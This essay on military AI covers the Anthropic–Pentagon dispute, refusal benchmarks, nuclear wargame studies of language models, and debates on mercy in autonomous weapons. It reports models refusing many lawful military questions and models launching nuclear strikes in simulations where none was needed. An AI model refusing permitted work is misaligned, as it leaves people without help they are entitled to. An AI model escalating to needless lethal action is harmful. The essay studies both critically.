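Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days later.

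In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's case on weapons mainly as an argument about reliability. He says that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He adds that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment that professional soldiers show every day. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

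Amodei also concedes that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He says Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

The Pentagon's case concerns its authority and its dependence on suppliers. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that "we only allow all lawful use", according to an interview with Amodei on Singju Post, a transcript site. Hegseth's central point, as Eastman (2026) summarises it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

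On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would challenge the designation in court.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal powers, and the courts reached different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic more widely for refusing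 its terms.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 procurement-security law. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding the kind of national-security risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

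The two sides' main arguments about weapons do not really conflict. Anthropic could be right that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could be right that the decision to use them is its own. Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. But a company that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for use in weapons, just as a brake manufacturer might refuse to supply brakes for a vehicle too heavy for them.

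"Any lawful use" is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because there is no treaty on them and the most specific limits are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. Amodei similarly says that the law on surveillance has not caught up with what AI can do.

If a supplier's limit is in the contract, the military knows about it in advance and can buy from someone else, but it has no time to find an alternative if it first learns of the limit through a refusal during an operation. The Pentagon's worry about dependence is much stronger in the second case, which a model's training can produce without anyone having negotiated the limit.

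### How often language models refuse

Two tests from 2026 measured how often language models refuse lawful military requests, with very different results.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without help from AI. The veterans chose questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2% across the models. Some models also deflected by changing the subject or answering only in generalities.

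| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

The remaining responses were blank or said that the model lacked the information. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it responded directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

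*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Most models refused none of the questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. DeepSeek R1, which had refused about a quarter of the veterans' questions, refused 1.3% of these.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. The veterans deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse, whereas Johns and colleagues checked theirs by hand to avoid violent wording. Answering a multiple-choice question about a rule also requires less of a model than giving practical help. Neither figure measures how often a model would refuse in ordinary work at a headquarters. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has an interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse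 too much. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both tests.

High refusal rates are not evidence of good judgment about force. Both tests used requests for information rather than orders to fire, and neither compared lawful requests with unlawful ones. Suppose a model refuses 95% of lawful requests and 99% of unlawful ones, and one request in a hundred is unlawful. A refusal then raises the chance that the request was unlawful from 1% to only about 1.04%. An officer would learn almost nothing from the refusal and would soon look for a model that answered.

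Some of the refusals seem to have been reactions to vocabulary. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about the weapons control statuses used in air defence. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to set off the models' safeguards against violence. For the same reason, a model could refuse to tell a soldier when he must *not* shoot.

FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse a legitimate request but keep safety behaviour that doesn't obstruct missions. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's output against military rules and sends doubtful cases to a person. A military could combine the two by having a model that answers its soldiers' questions and a separate check on any order to fire. The check would use rules that the military's own commanders and lawyers had written and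 could read.

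## How often people and AI models hold back

Judging whether a machine would hold its fire more or less often than a person requires first measuring how often people do, and the most famous measurement is unreliable. A language model's refusal to answer a soldier's question does not count as holding fire, because it has not spared anyone's life.

### Marshall's riflemen

S.L.A. Marshall was the US Army's deputy historian for the European theatre in the Second World War. American Heritage reports that in *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that no more than a fifth of the men in any American infantry unit in combat, and generally as few as 15%, ever fired their weapons. He later put the figure at 55% for the Korean War, and HistoryNet reports that he thought it not unusual for close to 100% to fire in Vietnam. These figures suggest that most soldiers once held back and that the Army changed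 this.

Marshall said he had questioned about 400 companies of some 125 soldiers each straight after combat, which would be 50,000 men. Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college, studied Marshall's papers and concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention", according to History News Network. HistoryNet reports that Marshall's surviving notes contain no record of him asking a soldier whether he had fired. American Heritage's *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire* (2025) is a letter about the dispute from a wartime assistant who had shared a foxhole with Marshall, and even he conceded that Marshall tended to overdramatise himself.

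The missing notes do not prove that most riflemen fired. They mean that nobody has a trustworthy count from Marshall either way.

Even if Marshall's figure of 15% were sound, it would not measure forbearance. A rifleman may hold fire because he is terrified, because he can't see anyone to shoot at, or because a muzzle flash would reveal his position. To measure forbearance, Marshall would have needed to count the men who had a clear shot, knew they were allowed to take it, and chose not to. Orwell's decision not to shoot a soldier who was holding up his trousers is one such case, but a single anecdote can't show how common they are.

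### Misconduct in Iraq

Arkin's evidence that human soldiers set a low standard comes largely from the US Army. In 2006 its Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking a civilian. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian.

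The angriest respondents were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. That fits Arkin's argument that a machine without anger would avoid some abuses.

These are answers on a questionnaire, so some respondents may have hidden what they did, and those who reported hostile opinions may not have acted on them. The one-in-ten figure also combines kicking a person with breaking a door. More importantly for a comparison with weapons, the survey has no figure for how often soldiers shot people unlawfully or spared people they could lawfully have shot. It supports Arkin's claim that soldiers break the rules fairly often, but it can't support a claim that robots would break them less often, because that depends on how often the robots' software would mistake civilians for fighters.

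### Shooting under stress

In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012), 36 police officers watched videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered. In half of the test, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets back at the officers. When the cannon was on, the officers shot surrendering suspects more often and aimed less accurately. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers were acting more on what they expected to see than on what they saw.

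A robot would have the advantage of not fearing the cannon. But the officers' mistake was to shoot people they were forbidden to shoot, which in a machine would be called a failure of the veto. The experiment included no suspects whom officers were free either to shoot or to spare.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, controls his emotions and reliably does what he means to do. He draws on decades of psychological research on how decisions in combat are affected by cognitive and social biases, physiological limits, the constraints of the situation, and emotions such as stress and anger. Since real soldiers don't match this ideal, and sensors and AI are improving quickly, he thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons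 comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

Heller is right about the imaginary soldier, but the psychology supports only half of his forecast. A list of human failings can lower the standard a machine has to meet, but it does not show that any machine meets it. Some of those failings also lead to less shooting. A soldier who freezes, or who is too tired to notice a man in a doorway, spares someone by accident. Heller's separate reply to people who value a soldier's compassion addresses whether compassion is needed, not how often it stops a soldier from shooting.

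### Every input agreed

Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was with his US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

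A rule of abstaining under uncertainty might not have helped, because Ramos had little reason to feel uncertain. Suppose the movement was initially as likely to be friendly as hostile, and each of the three reports was five times as likely if the movement was hostile than if it was friendly. If the reports were independent, they raised the odds that it was hostile to 125 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But the snipers and gunners may have seen what the intercepts had led them to expect. If so, the three reports provided little more evidence than one, and the odds were closer to 5 to 1, or about 83%. A drone that treated the reports as independent would have made the same mistake with more than 99% confidence.

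Ramos nevertheless defends human judgement. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but he wants AI to inform the decision, not make it. He writes that soldiers use context and behaviour to work out whether a figure in a second-storey window is hanging out laundry or preparing to fire, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

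Ramos's own case fits this view poorly. The human judgement he defends failed on the ridge, despite good communications and elite troops. He probably lacked reliable information about where his own men were, and a machine with that information could have applied a very simple veto on firing near them. The case is better evidence that a person can answer for a decision, since Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

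One incident cannot show how often human judgement fails. Ramos and his snipers may have held fire correctly many times, but journalists rarely write about patrols that shoot no one.

### Approving targets at machine speed

Ramos knew the men whose reports he relied on, but commanders in the American war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, also relied on software. Lyngaas reported for CNN that AI tools such as Claude sifted data from satellites and intercepted signals and flagged potential targets.

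In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that the Pentagon's systems had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. That averages more than 170 a day over the 75 days from the start of the war to his testimony. He also said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but this presumably refers to one step in a longer process, because the same statement says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours.

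Stanley does not report how many proposed targets people rejected or how long they spent on each, which would help measure restraint. A low rejection rate could mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewers were careless. The military could find out which by planting known mistakes in the list.

Members of Congress had trouble getting even basic information, but NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, as confident that a person is in the loop during strikes.

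The worst known failure came on the first day, when an American cruise missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. The school had also gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Air Force Times reported that former military officials blamed outdated data that people had entered into the Pentagon's Maven targeting platform.

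It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. But human error and AI could both have contributed, since a human error in a database does more damage when software turns it into a target and nobody has time to recheck it. Human approval did not stop the attack, and a reviewer using the same maps would have had no reason to object.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence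 in the Military Domain*). None represented the Pentagon. The witnesses' warning is plausible, but it is expert opinion rather than a measurement of human approval.

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, provide some support for this. Just Security cites reporting that Lavender's operators often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

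American proposals to slow approval are modest. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's paper, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Five seconds is long enough to notice a red cross on a roof, but not to discover that a map is out of date. For Stanley's 13,000 targets, the minimum would add up to about 18 hours over the whole campaign.

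Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. This is a better idea, provided the source is current. The faulty information at Minab reportedly came from people, so checking the target against a human-made map could have confirmed the mistake.

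### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has published a count of how often armed drones refrain from firing. Researchers have instead asked language models to advise or play national leaders in imaginary crises. Studies in 2024 found that models tended to escalate, and researchers have since run larger and more varied tests on newer models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another and against copies of themselves. They played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances (86%), Gemini in 11 of 14 (79%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 of 14 (64%). With so few appearances, the differences between the models could easily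 be chance.

Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never reached it, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

The list included eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of the six games without a deadline but in all eight games with a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have greatly overstated its restraint.

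Payne's games had winners and losers, and conceding made a player more likely to lose. The models' refusal to concede may reflect how they play games more than how they would treat an enemy at their mercy. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's story.

The models looked much more cautious on a different set of questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts and ran each prompt five times on each model, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

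No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. When asked whether to cooperate on arms control, ERNIE, a Chinese model, cooperated 59% of the time and GPT-5.2 56%, while Gemini declined 69% of the time.

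Models evidently take peaceful options when these don't amount to giving in. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model could decline to escalate without conceding anything to the other side.

The answers were unstable, however. All five runs of a crisis prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The average share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The countries' real policies may partly explain that difference, but they can't explain the disagreement between runs of the same prompt, where only the order of the options changed. Discretion means judging the particular case, so a model that spares a city on one run and threatens it on the next shows little discretion.

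### A launch that was allowed but unnecessary

The closest thing to a test of forbearance is a game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). A model advises Alpha, a country competing with Beta for a resource. It is the last round, and Alpha has nuclear weapons ready while Beta has none, so a launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. In one version, Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. In another, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without launching. The rules permit a launch in both versions, and the prompt contains no mention of civilians or ethics.

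Touchent ran each version 30 times per model and language. The table gives the share of runs in which the model launched.

| Model | Launch needed to win, in English | Launch unnecessary, in English | Launch unnecessary, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
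| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Four models launched every time in English although they had already won. They behaved like triggers, launching because the option was available and guaranteed victory. When Claude Opus didn't need to launch, it passed up a permitted and certain win in all 30 runs, much as a sniper might let a man go because killing him would make no difference. It can't have been following a flat rule against nuclear weapons, since it usually launched when it needed to.

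That is encouraging, but with no launches in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The model could also still order conventional attacks, so holding back from a launch was not necessarily mercy. Touchent compares two restrained Japanese answers with launches in English, and in both Japanese answers the model chose the most forceful conventional attack. The permission to launch also came from the rules of a game. Destroying a defenceless country would be unlawful in a real war, so the model may have been applying a prohibition it had learned, and abandoning it when it was about to lose.

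Sonnet's restraint also depended on details that should not matter. When Touchent added an instruction to write all reasoning in English, Sonnet's launch rate in the unnecessary case rose from 40% to 93%. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Sonnet launched less often when its written reasoning used moral language. In the 30 original English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 with moral language and 11 of the other 17. Touchent points out that this does not prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produces both together.

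Touchent also told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win. Several models refused to answer when he asked about a nuclear strike directly, so he presented it as a board game.

### What nobody has measured

The human and machine figures measure different things, so they can't show whether people or machines are more restrained. Marshall's 15% was a share of infantrymen, the Army's 10% was the share of people who admitted to abuse, and Sonnet's 40% was a share of runs of a single imaginary decision.

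In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues put national security experts and language models through the same wargame, a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the players chose a country's strategy rather than deciding whether to shoot a lawful target, and the models are now old. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios and recommend collecting some.

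No known study has measured how often people and machines hold back on the same task. Researchers could give soldiers and a weapon's software the same simulated engagements, in which the target is certainly lawful, the rules of engagement allow the shot, and nobody has ordered it. They would record who fired, then change one detail at a time, such as whether the target is eating or whether his death would affect the battle. They would need to repeat each case, because a single run can't distinguish mercy from a random decision not to fire.

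The soldiers would know that the man on the screen was not real, and some AI models can now tell when they are being tested, so both might act differently in combat. Orwell's enemy was a real man running along a trench, which may have been the main reason Orwell did not shoot him.

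## Whether machine restraint can replace human discretion

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along its top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He later wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, so mercy was not his only reason for holding fire.

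The philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with several others about "naked soldiers", enemies who are bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun when a soldier takes aim at them. In the passage Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men. But he thinks soldiers who decline to do so have grasped something central to those rules, which is that the enemy is a person whose life is worth as much as their own.

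Several critics of autonomous weapons build on these cases. Their shared argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of war leaves soldiers free to spare lawful targets.
2. Some soldiers do spare them.
3. That freedom is valuable.
4. A machine cannot exercise it.
5. So replacing soldiers with machines loses something valuable, even if the machines obey every rule.

### What the critics think would be lost

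Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes what he calls the Argument from Human Agency. He argues that a person can refuse to carry out an order to kill, but an autonomous weapon that has selected a human target will attack, and nobody can then revise the decision. In his view, killing someone can be permissible and still undesirable, especially in war, where people often die only because they were in the wrong place. He does not claim that enemy soldiers have a right to be spared.

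Orwell was not quite refusing an order when he held his fire, because nobody had ordered him to shoot that particular man. An army could punish every refusal of an order and still leave its soldiers free to let a man run past.

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, gave two reasons for keeping people involved. A person may hold back from a lawful killing, so machines that used all the force the law allows would take lives that people would have spared. The target of a machine also cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity, even in vain. Heyns saw this as a violation of dignity, and argued that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life.

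The UN Human Rights Committee, on which Heyns and Shany served, adopted part of this view in a 2019 comment on the right to life. It said states should not use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless they have established that doing so respects that right.

Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whatever the motive. A soldier may spare someone out of compassion, on principle or on a "sheer whim", and as long as that can happen, the outcome is not fixed in advance. They link this to the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people should be part-authors of their own lives. The soldier keeps some control over what he does, and his target can hope to be spared. Their other worry, that machines would always use as much force as the law allows, doesn't depend on anyone's dignity.

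In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that soldiers have a legal duty to exercise discretion continually during combat, and that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot do so. They draw this duty from administrative law, which governs how officials use power over individuals. The duty is to consider each particular case, so a soldier can fulfill it and still decide to kill, just as an official can read an application carefully and still reject it.

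### Whether orders leave any discretion

One objection is that armies give orders so that soldiers will not reconsider everything. On another of Raz's theories, an order is an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on one's own weighing of the arguments. A gunner ordered to shell a crossroads is not supposed to reconsider whether it is worth shelling. He must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, but he should be able to recognise one without the kind of inquiry an administrative court would expect. If so, a machine that carries out a lawful order omits nothing that the law required of the gunner.

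This is a good reply to Lieblich and Benvenisti when a commander has ordered a specific attack. It does not apply to Orwell, who had general permission to shoot at the enemy and had to decide for himself whether to shoot the man in front of him. An autonomous weapon searching an area is in Orwell's position, because nobody has yet considered the person it finds.

An article in Just Security about the Israeli military argues that when lawyers clear operations in advance, legal reasoning replaces combatants' "gut-feeling" and lets them stop thinking about human rights. Soldiers can still feel revulsion at an order that every lawyer has approved. The case for keeping them depends largely on their emotions, because a soldier who contributed only legal reasoning would add nothing that a machine lacked when carrying out an order lawyers had already cleared.

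### Compassion and cruelty in the same soldier

Heller thinks that emotions are a poor reason to prefer people to machines. Soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and panic, and he notes that one project was tracking twenty conflicts in which more than 1,000 civilians a year were dying in deliberate killings. Compassion also cannot prevent misidentification, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter does not know that he is aiming at a civilian. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

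These are strong reasons to want weapons that cannot take revenge, but weaker reasons to give up on mercy in machines, because the capacity for compassion comes with the capacity for cruelty only in people. An engineer who wanted a machine to hold fire on enemy soldiers who are bathing would not have to make it capable of rage.

Heller argues that the mere possibility that soldiers will spare an enemy counts for little, since nearly 90% of them will kill when the law allows it. He bases this on a Vietnam War figure for how many soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. Like Marshall's figures, it does not measure how often soldiers pass up a permitted shot, because a soldier who fired in one battle may have let someone go in the next.

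Heller is more persuasive about distance. Compassion doesn't change what a bombardier does at 25,000 feet, or what a rocket launcher's crew does 50 miles from its target. Leveringhaus largely agrees, though he points out that someone still has to press the button. How much mercy an army would lose therefore depends on whom the machine replaces. Replacing the rocket crew with a munition that searches for radars would lose hardly any, but replacing a sniper or an infantry patrol could lose a good deal.

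Distance is a bigger problem for Shany and Shereshevsky, who say a formal ability to choose is enough. They do not extend their objection to software that only recommends targets, since an operator can always decline, even if he rarely does. Schwarz and Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, cite a report of an American system in which operators could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Each operator can still formally decline, but if he never does, he saves nobody, and any hope his targets have of being spared is mistaken.

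### What it costs to spare an enemy

Another of Walzer's cases comes from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he had wandered into their line of fire. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant thought they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant because the German had trained to kill and, if he lived, "that is precisely what he will do later."

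Generals face the same choice on a larger scale. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) recalls that Ulysses Grant watched Confederate troops flee Richmond across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War. Grant did not bring up his artillery because, he said, he did not have the heart to fire on defeated men and hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week, those troops fought his men in some of the most desperate battles of the war, while Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

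Zając concludes that ordinary soldiers on the just side of a war probably do more harm than good, on average, when they spare enemies who could still fight. An ordinary soldier usually can't tell how dangerous that enemy will be later, and sparing him risks the lives of the soldier's comrades as well as his own.

Both writers seem to overestimate how many deaths result from sparing an enemy. Suppose two armies of 100,000 fight a war in which each kills 20,000 of the other's soldiers. The average soldier then kills 0.2 enemies, and one spared halfway through the war will kill about 0.1 more. On those figures, ten acts of mercy save ten lives and lead to about one death. Mercy may still be a mistake if the spared soldier is a sniper, if he reports a position, or if sparing many like him decides who wins. Zając would also deny that a soldier fighting for an aggressor has the same claim to life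 as one resisting him. But to reject mercy on that ground alone, someone would have to value each life on his own side about ten times as highly as an enemy's.

Using machines also strengthens the case for mercy. If robots fight at the front, a spared enemy mostly threatens equipment. Zając himself says machines could take risks to capture people because they have no lives to protect. His strongest reason against mercy, the danger to comrades, is therefore much weaker in the wars he is discussing.

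He allows some exceptions. In a war that is unjust on both sides, as he thinks the First World War was, conscripts who spared one another could start a local truce. He also considers child soldiers innocent, along with men who fight because someone has threatened to kill them and their families. But he thinks such cases are too rare to justify banning a whole class of weapons, and he would deal with many of them through rules of engagement that require machines to capture such fighters where possible.

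He also predicts that armies would stop sending poorly trained conscripts against robots, as they stopped sending cavalry against machine guns. This is optimistic, because armies kept sending infantry against machine guns throughout the First World War.

Leveringhaus accepts, as do Shany and Shereshevsky, that a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of mercy and justify autonomous weapons, but all three want the weapons' defenders to prove the reduction first. Suppose that replacing a patrol with drones would save 40 civilians over a year but kill 30 lawful targets whom the patrol would have spared. Leveringhaus could accept the exchange if there were good evidence that the 40 would be saved. He and Zając disagree mostly about how much weight to give the 30 deaths and who has to supply the evidence.

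### Heller's exchange with his critics

The Harvard National Security Journal later published replies to Heller's article, along with his response. Schwarz and Renic accused him of comparing flawed people with an ideal machine. They wrote that military data are often incomplete or wrong, and that some of his evidence for accurate machine vision came from companies' own publicity. They also argued that a soldier who does not know whom he is shooting at still understands what it means to kill a person, whereas a machine matches a pattern.

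In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepted much of the criticism of the technology. He replied that his claim is a prediction about how well machines will eventually obey the law, and that he would join the campaign for a ban if it proved wrong. He complained that his critics never explain how a soldier's understanding of death makes war less violent. He also repeated that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it.

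Heller is right to ask for an explanation, because understanding doesn't help the person being targeted if it never changes whether anyone fires. But he mainly measures legal compliance, which doesn't capture the loss that worries the other side. A weapon that kills 1,000 lawful targets and one that kills 600 and captures 400 have the same compliance record if neither breaks a rule.

A footnote in Heller's reply suggests that he would not be indifferent between them. He writes that it is "always better to disable a combatant instead of killing him", although the law does not require it. If so, restraint beyond what the law requires has some value even on his view, and a comparison of soldiers with machines should measure it.

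### Dignity, hope and the right reasons

Zając reviews the arguments that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the soldiers they attack, and thinks that only the argument about the absence of mercy holds up. Heyns had said that a machine reduces its target to an object. Zając answers that soldiers in combat also treat their enemies as threats to be stopped, and that a machine obeying the law would have to stop attacking once its target surrendered. Leveringhaus similarly compares autonomous weapons to a mortar crew, who may never learn which enemy soldiers they killed or why those particular soldiers died. If choosing victims this impersonally violates their dignity, then ordinary artillery violates it too.

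The argument about hope is harder to assess. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft could have been merciful. It hardly seems less cruel if he was never going to show mercy. A man under a small drone usually cannot tell whether somebody is flying it, so he may hope for mercy from a machine or despair while a sympathetic pilot watches him. Because his hope depends on what he believes about the drone, a ban would protect that hope only if he knew about the ban and trusted his enemy to obey it.

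Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They compare the machine to a sociopath who follows every rule of war but cares about none of the people the rules protect. They think most of us would not want an army to recruit him, even if we were sure he would follow the rules. They regard this as a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but think large enough benefits could outweigh it.

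Zając replies that we are uneasy about the sociopath mostly because we doubt he would behave. He also separates the worth of an action from the credit due to the person who does it. If the sociopath were helping to defend a country against invasion, we would hardly ask him to stop because of his motives, and many ordinary soldiers enlist for pay or adventure.

The same distinction applies to sparing people. Orwell's fellow feeling makes what he did admirable, but the man holding up his trousers would also have lived if Orwell's rifle had jammed. A soldier who held back for a reason, however, will probably do so again when the reason recurs, while a rifle that jammed today may fire tomorrow at someone in the same position. So even someone who cares only about how many people live has grounds to want a weapon's restraint to follow reasons, whether or not the weapon can deserve moral credit.

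### Sparing one target in ten at random

Engineers could try to disprove the remaining premise, that a machine cannot exercise this freedom. Three hypothetical drones each complete every legal and technical check before the question of mercy comes up. The target is lawful, the rules of engagement allow the shot, and nobody has ordered it.

The simplest drone that can refrain from permitted lethal action draws a random number and holds fire one time in ten. If soldiers would have spared a tenth of their targets, the drone saves as many lives as they would have. Neither the commander nor the target can predict whether it will fire.

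A weapon that randomly spares one in ten permitted targets does not respond to the person in front of it. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 targets are naked soldiers. It will spare about ten of them, along with about 90 other people, some of whom are about to shoot somebody. Human soldiers who spared only the naked soldiers would also spare 100 people, including the 90 or so naked soldiers the weapon would attack.

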